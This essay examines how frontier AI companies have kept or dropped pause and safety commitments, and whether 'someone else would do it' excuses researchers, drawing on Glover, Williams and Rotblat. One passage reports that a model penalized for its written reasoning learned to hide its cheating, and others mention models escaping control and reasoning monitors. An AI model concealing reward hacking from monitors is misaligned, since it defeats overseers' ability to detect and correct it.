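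Anthropic expanded on this in June. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the company's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up." Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country, all at or near the frontier, stopped under the same conditions.

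This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it already had well-funded competitors and OpenAI was ahead of it. At that time, Anthropic could reasonably have hoped that governments and other companies would adopt matching rules. By 2026 it could see that no binding ones had appeared. A pause was also much closer to being necessary by then, and would have hurt the company far more.

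The binary trigger gave Anthropic a reason to choose tests that its models would not fail, or to read unclear results generously, because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached the threshold. A flexible policy weakens that temptation because a bad result no longer forces the company to stop. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken its word.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

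The leading companies' promises were already conditional before February. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's stated reason was that its contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

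OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has contained a similar provision since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and still protects the public better than the rival does. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

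The reasoning behind these exceptions is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If someone can already use a rival's unguarded model to help build a weapon, a second model that can be used the same way may add little danger. But a second system that might escape human control adds another chance of catastrophe, so one company's carelessness is a poor reason for another to train such a system.

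### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but the promise would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

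OpenAI's promise goes further than a pause, because keeping it would mean using its staff and computers to help a competitor. This would also reduce competition without letting a less careful company take the lead. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project is safety-conscious, shares the right values and is close enough to AGI. It has not stopped competing with Anthropic, although by 2026 employees of both companies were warning that AI research might soon be automated.

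The clause's current status is unclear. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) reports that the principles the company published that April do not repeat it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign about OpenAI's conversion from nonprofit control, listed the clause among the protections the conversion could affect. Altman has also moved away from the thinking behind it. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things," and he now wants to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. Someone with that view would be reluctant to help one company build AGI first, even a careful one.

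### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI acted on its own policy in August 2026. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. Li (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* that, after running tests, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but kept testing the model. Li calls this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back development over security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed Astra's wider release.

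Eleven days later, OpenAI went further. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of growing risk, and described work to secure its research systems and monitor models' reasoning. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models in September, and that it admitted this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

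These pauses are the best evidence that a policy written years in advance can affect a company's behavior when following it becomes expensive. But the pauses were short. By September 6, a month after the first announcement, Willison was referring to Astra as a released model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had made Astra safe enough by then or had decided it could wait no longer.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions suspicions that companies were slowing down to control their spending before selling shares, or because they had run out of computing power. He also thinks they may have been frightened by what they were seeing.

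### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's own policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speedup or only expects it. After METR published its measurements on November 5, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, as Mowshowitz reports. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

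The 2023 policy would have required a company that reached a threshold without adequate safeguards to stop. The February version let Anthropic choose its response. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company needed time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the internal numerical values that a thief could copy. The delay did not follow any particular incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier.

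Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His estimate is so much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, so the training run can start later with better methods. Amodei expects this research to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

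Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls the rule an experiment. If a new model would make researchers one and a half times as fast, each wait would set their work back by less than five days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule as progress accelerated, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

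The 14-day rule limits recursive self-improvement but doesn't reject it, since Anthropic may use the new model to improve its successor from day 15. Still, of the limits companies have adopted, it comes closest to rejecting the faster route itself, because it applies to a way of building every later model, not just to one model as the postponed training run does.

In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and be turning to the later stages anyway. Others reply that with a false public claim, Anthropic would risk exposure by whistleblowers and lose its reputation for little gain. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could settle the question if the company let them see its training schedule and publish their findings.

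Another commenter defends Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If AGI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. Under the earlier formula for two developers, with a 5% risk on the slower route, stopping would be safer only if the rival were less than 43% likely to go ahead. The calculation depends on Anthropic being right that its system would be half as dangerous as the rival's.

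Google DeepMind has described the method more favorably. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November that recursive self-improvement was partly responsible for the recent gains in Google's Gemini models and for their faster releases, according to 凤凰网. Ten days earlier, he had said on the company's podcast that AI agents were proposing and testing hypotheses, training experimental models and checking the results. He was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, since people still direct this work. But his account shows why Anthropic would find it hard to keep to a wait longer than 14 days on its own, since a competitor was crediting the same method with helping it catch up.

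### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, just before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web reported that the signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral pauses. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

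Both criticisms accurately describe what Anthropic did. It withdrew the promise, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Whether this makes Anthropic unsafe depends partly on which developers it is compared with. It plainly takes more risk than a developer that refuses the fast route. It may take less than its competitors, though a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be too dangerous.

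In his essay twelve days later, Amodei defended Anthropic's record, writing that it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it requires such sacrifices, and that on other occasions circumstances outsiders can't see have forced its decisions.

### Promises made before the cost is known

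The promises that would have required the most sacrifice have been the least durable. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as the danger that the pause was meant to address came closer, and OpenAI left its promise to assist a rival out of its new principles. The limits that companies have kept were mostly brief, and the companies chose them when they could already estimate what they would give up. OpenAI's August pause is a partial exception because it followed from an older policy, but OpenAI still decided how much work to stop and for how long.

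A simple example shows why this pattern is likely to continue. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of value, in staff and trust, by breaking a promise to pause. It will keep the promise if pausing would lose it 4 units, but break it if pausing would lose it 50. The promise is therefore reliable only when the company loses little by pausing. But the most dangerous models are likely to be the most capable, which are also the most valuable to train and sell, so the promise tends to fail when people need it most. A company with good intentions will accept a larger loss before giving in, but an executive who sincerely believes that rivals are worse will also have a sincere reason to break the promise.

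Early promises are still useful because they give employees and outsiders something to hold a company to. The Center for AI Safety could criticize Anthropic's February decision because Anthropic had written the original promise down. But if a pause would mean a loss of 50 for the company, someone has to make the promise hold by imposing a penalty larger than 50, or by binding the company's rivals as well so that the loss is smaller.

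A small rule that applies to every new model also lets a company show, before the stakes are highest, whether it follows the rule. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. The postponed training run will be an earlier test, since Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. He has not published the standard this work must meet, so if training begins on schedule, outsiders will have little way to tell whether Anthropic met the standard or lowered it.

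## Does it excuse a researcher that someone else would do the work?

Companies can take the fast route only if people agree to build it for them. A researcher asked to help might argue that someone equally able would do the same work, so refusing would change nothing and taking part does no harm. When Coxon resigned, he challenged his colleagues on this reasoning, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

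The excuse relies on the predictions that someone else will fill the post and will work just as quickly and well. Even if both are right, it doesn't follow that the researcher does no harm. Suppose two gunmen shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Neither gunman changed the outcome, but few people would call either of them harmless. The excuse works only for someone who judges each act by the difference it makes to what happens, which is roughly what philosophers call consequentialism.

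The excuse could also cover far worse jobs than AI research. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. Glover was a consequentialist, so he couldn't simply forbid such work and had to explain what was wrong with the excuse.

### George and the weapons laboratory

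In 1973 another British philosopher, Bernard Williams, invented a case in which the excuse looks even better. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* gives a shortened version. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons, which George opposes. If he turns the post down, it will go to someone without such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

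George's refusal would therefore make things slightly worse, both for his family and for the world. Anthropic's founders reasoned much the same way about a whole company. Utilitarians, who want to produce the most well-being overall, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubted that this was right, and certainly that it was obvious. He thought the utilitarian answer left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that he was attacking "negative responsibility," the idea that people are also answerable for what others do.

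But George can do good in the laboratory only by doing the job worse than his rival would. If he works just as hard, the weapons will arrive just as soon, so he would have to work slowly and hide it. Glover considers a scientist who plans to do barely enough to avoid being fired. He warns that a person who lies at work every day will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere, and may come to feel a self-disgust that no clever justification removes. A worried engineer who joins a team building more capable models faces the same difficulty, since doing the job well speeds up the fast route. An engineer who works on safety avoids it, because the company is paying for the work the engineer wants to do.

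### Small effects on speed and quality

A replacement is rarely identical or immediate, so a resignation usually slows a project a little. Glover thinks people dismiss such effects because they compare them with the size of the whole problem. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has taken enough for any villager to notice, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

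A small share of a very large harm can be large. Suppose 1,000 researchers would reach AGI in two years. One resigns, the post stays empty for three months, and the replacement is 90% as productive. AGI arrives just under four hours later. If an extra year of safety work would lower the risk of killing everyone by 5 percentage points, those hours would save about 170,000 lives on average. Even if AGI would end all deaths, only about 25,000 people would die because of the delay.

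A consequentialist accepts that small effects count but also has to ask whether they do good or harm. If waiting makes AGI hardly any safer, the same four-hour delay causes more deaths than it prevents. The delay may also achieve nothing if a rival is about to finish first.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that small advances can matter more than they seem to because progress builds on itself. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of users knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and companies then trained models to do it. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Conjecture quotes, thought other people would probably have developed the main method for training models on human ratings anyway, and that safety research contributes only a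 small part of AI progress. Their disagreement is largely about how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. A researcher who is a month ahead of everyone else speeds up the field by about a month at most, however important the idea is.

### Many people with the same excuse

If every researcher relies on the excuse that someone else would do the work, together they build something none of them would have built alone. Kagan (2011) describes the puzzle this creates for consequentialists. The result is bad if enough people take part, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference.

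Sometimes one person's refusal does stop a project, though that person doesn't know beforehand that it will. Suppose 400 people have the skills for a project that needs 350 of them. If exactly 50 others refuse, one more refusal stops it. A researcher who thinks every number of other refusals from 0 to 399 is equally likely has a 1-in-400 chance of stopping the project, so the expected effect of refusing is 1/400 of the effect of stopping it. But a researcher who is confident that only about ten others will refuse has almost no chance of stopping it.

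Glover doesn't think it helps to answer the excuse with the common question "What if everyone did the same?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the question has to describe the act in full. If everyone took such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, still nothing would change. And a person who ignores what others will do may cause a disaster, like a country that disarms alone because it would be best if every country disarmed.

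A better consequentialist answer is to change what the others do. In the example, 51 researchers could each promise to leave if the other 50 did, and nobody would have to give up a job for nothing. Individuals would then be making the kind of agreement that companies want from their rivals. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement made no such promise.

### Responsibility for one's own acts

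Williams's objection remains even if nobody can organize such a promise. A researcher might say, "AGI may arrive by the fast route, but not through me." Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can refuse to take part in lies even if lies come to rule the world.

Glover replies that people who follow this principle may protect their own moral purity while leaving other people worse off. He retells a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. Other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover also thinks people confuse judging acts with judging characters. We can admire someone who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he made the wrong choice.

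Williams anticipated part of this. He thought a person's horror at taking part expresses a moral judgment, and that someone who treats it as just an unpleasant feeling loses their integrity. Glover answers that people can examine such feelings and reject some of them without losing their integrity. Glover might feel revulsion at animal experiments, for example, but decide on reflection that medical research justifies some of them.

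Glover's criticism is strong when refusing makes things worse, as it does for George. It hardly applies to the ordinary excuse that refusing makes no difference. If that is true, the researcher can keep clean hands without harming anyone else, except perhaps dependents. A consequentialist can then object only to what the researcher and any dependents would lose, and an unwillingness to gamble with other people's lives can reasonably be enough to decide against the work.

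### When a researcher is hard to replace

Glover admits that the excuse might sometimes hold. His example is an obscure scientist with a large family to support, no influence over colleagues and almost no chance of other work. Few researchers at frontier AI companies are in that position. The companies compete hard for them, which suggests that equally good people are hard to find.

Hiring a replacement from another lab also leaves a vacancy there. If OpenAI replaces a researcher with someone from Anthropic, the industry is still one person short until a newcomer joins it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, which takes more labor away from the race than moving to a competitor would.

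AI is changing how replaceable researchers are. If it multiplies their labor by about ten, as Cotra guesses, a company loses much more output when one of them leaves, unless a colleague can quickly take over directing their AI agents. Once AI leads most of the research, the company will lose much less. A researcher who plans to refuse only at the last, most dangerous stage may find that the company no longer needs them.

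The excuse is weakest for someone whose refusal influences others. Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way. When one scientist turns down weapons work, the next can do so a little more easily. Glover also says that people who act on their own moral judgment help weaken the social pressure on everyone else. Williams thought George's situation wasn't public enough for this to matter, and that other people's minds were probably already made up.

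Coxon's resignation shows that an employee who isn't famous can sometimes have a large influence. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. Coxon may have made those calls more likely, but the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist had criticized the race before Coxon resigned.

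He also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That made him easier to believe. But his resignation is a poor guide to what the next one would achieve. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at the leading companies since 2023, and the earlier ones drew much less attention.

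### People who left

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. His own account, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. *Joseph Rotblat: A Man of Conscience in the Nuclear Age* quotes him explaining that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

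Rotblat (2001) writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that Germany had practically given up its bomb project, the threat that had kept him at work, as early as 1942. For about two years, scientists had been racing a rival that had nearly stopped. Their fear was reasonable at first, but someone who takes part because of a rival has to keep checking what the rival is doing.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

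Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the bomb, which the United States tested seven months later. It could hardly have prompted others to follow, because security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and he had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He achieved much more after the war, when he moved into medical physics, helped found an association that taught the public about nuclear energy, and brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together in the Pugwash conferences.

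Coxon and David Robinson could explain themselves immediately. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigor of a nuclear power plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures," which grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

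Coxon had worked on training more capable models, so his departure took some labor away from the fast route. Robinson had worked on safety, and if his successor is less careful, OpenAI's launches could become more dangerous. The main benefit of Robinson's leaving is that readers of the company's reports could now hear what the reports' lead writer thought of the company.

### Bengio's letter and the case for staying

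On October 8, 2026, five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Bengio addressed a letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work." He told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave. He rejected the claims that the United States must get ahead of China and that each company must get ahead of the others, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He also admitted that he had once played down the danger, believing "what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved.

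Bengio did not condemn researchers who stay at AI companies, and he acknowledged that they have "vastly more information and resources" than the public for making things better. But he argued that safety teams have not slowed the race enough, and that their work can conflict with the company's aim of getting its next model ready to release. He had a reason to favor leaving, since he was also recruiting for LawZero, while company researchers have their salaries as a reason to stay.

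The best evidence for staying is work that outsiders could not easily have done. OpenAI's researchers needed an advanced model of their own to discover that penalizing its written reasoning taught it to hide its cheating. OpenAI's staff also wrote the policy behind the August pause on Astra, and Anthropic could not move employees into safety work if everyone who cared about safety had left. These examples show that people inside the companies sometimes change what the companies do, though not that the companies are safe enough.

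Staff can also warn the public without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried. People took these statements seriously partly because both men still worked at Anthropic.

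Researchers who stay can't apply replaceability only when it suits them. If someone else would do their capabilities work, someone else might do their safety work too, and staying would achieve as little as leaving. They need a reason to think they would be harder to replace in the safety job. They may have one, since fewer people have both the skills and the concern for that work, and a company could replace them with someone who objects less. This is George's argument again, but it is better here because the researcher can do good by working hard.

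Safety research can also help a company sell its next model, and a researcher inside may be slow to notice when this has become its main effect. A researcher can guard against this by deciding in advance what would be a reason to leave, such as a release over the safety team's objections, and telling a friend outside the company. Rotblat had such a condition. He had joined to keep Germany from winning the war with an atomic bomb, and he left when that reason disappeared.

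Some people work in between the companies and their critics. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was moving to METR because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. As an evaluator, he might still see some of what employees see without working for the company he judges. But METR depends on companies for access, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in its last report. Carlsmith (2025) moved in the other direction, announcing in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a grant-making organization to help design Claude's character.

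### Four separate duties

A researcher who fears the fast route may have duties not to build it, not to publish results that speed it up, to warn others, and to help find a safer way. People can meet some of these duties without the others. Hubinger warns the public and still works at Anthropic, while Rotblat stopped working on the bomb but at first could not tell others why.

"Someone else would do it" is a better excuse for helping to build the faster route than for anything else a researcher might do, but it still fails for people with rare skills or influence. It is a better excuse for someone who maintains a company's payroll software than for someone who designs its training runs.

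A researcher who discovers a faster training method has a duty not to publish it, because silence can keep it from every rival at least until someone else finds it. If others are two years away, publishing could get it to them two years sooner. This duty applies equally to people who stay at a company and to those who leave knowing its secrets. But researchers also need to share evidence of danger, and a company can call almost anything sensitive. Researchers can often describe a fault, and how to test for it, without explaining how to build the system that has it.

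Even if another engineer would do the same work, a second warning isn't redundant. Coxon's claims became more credible when Hubinger and Marks confirmed them, so a researcher can't assume that one colleague's warning is enough. Employees have to respect legitimate secrets, and reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak may make others more cautious. A researcher who can't speak publicly may still be able to warn a regulator, a board member or an outside evaluator.

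A researcher who refuses the work can help find a safer route instead. LawZero, which is looking for one, had about 40 staff in July, so one more researcher would have increased its workforce by 2.5%, compared with 0.1% at a company with 1,000. The larger share matters only if LawZero's design has a real chance of working, and not everyone has the right skills to work on it. Others could work on monitoring, ways to verify an agreement, or narrow medical tools. Someone who does any of this also has a better answer to the people AGI might have saved than someone who only refuses.
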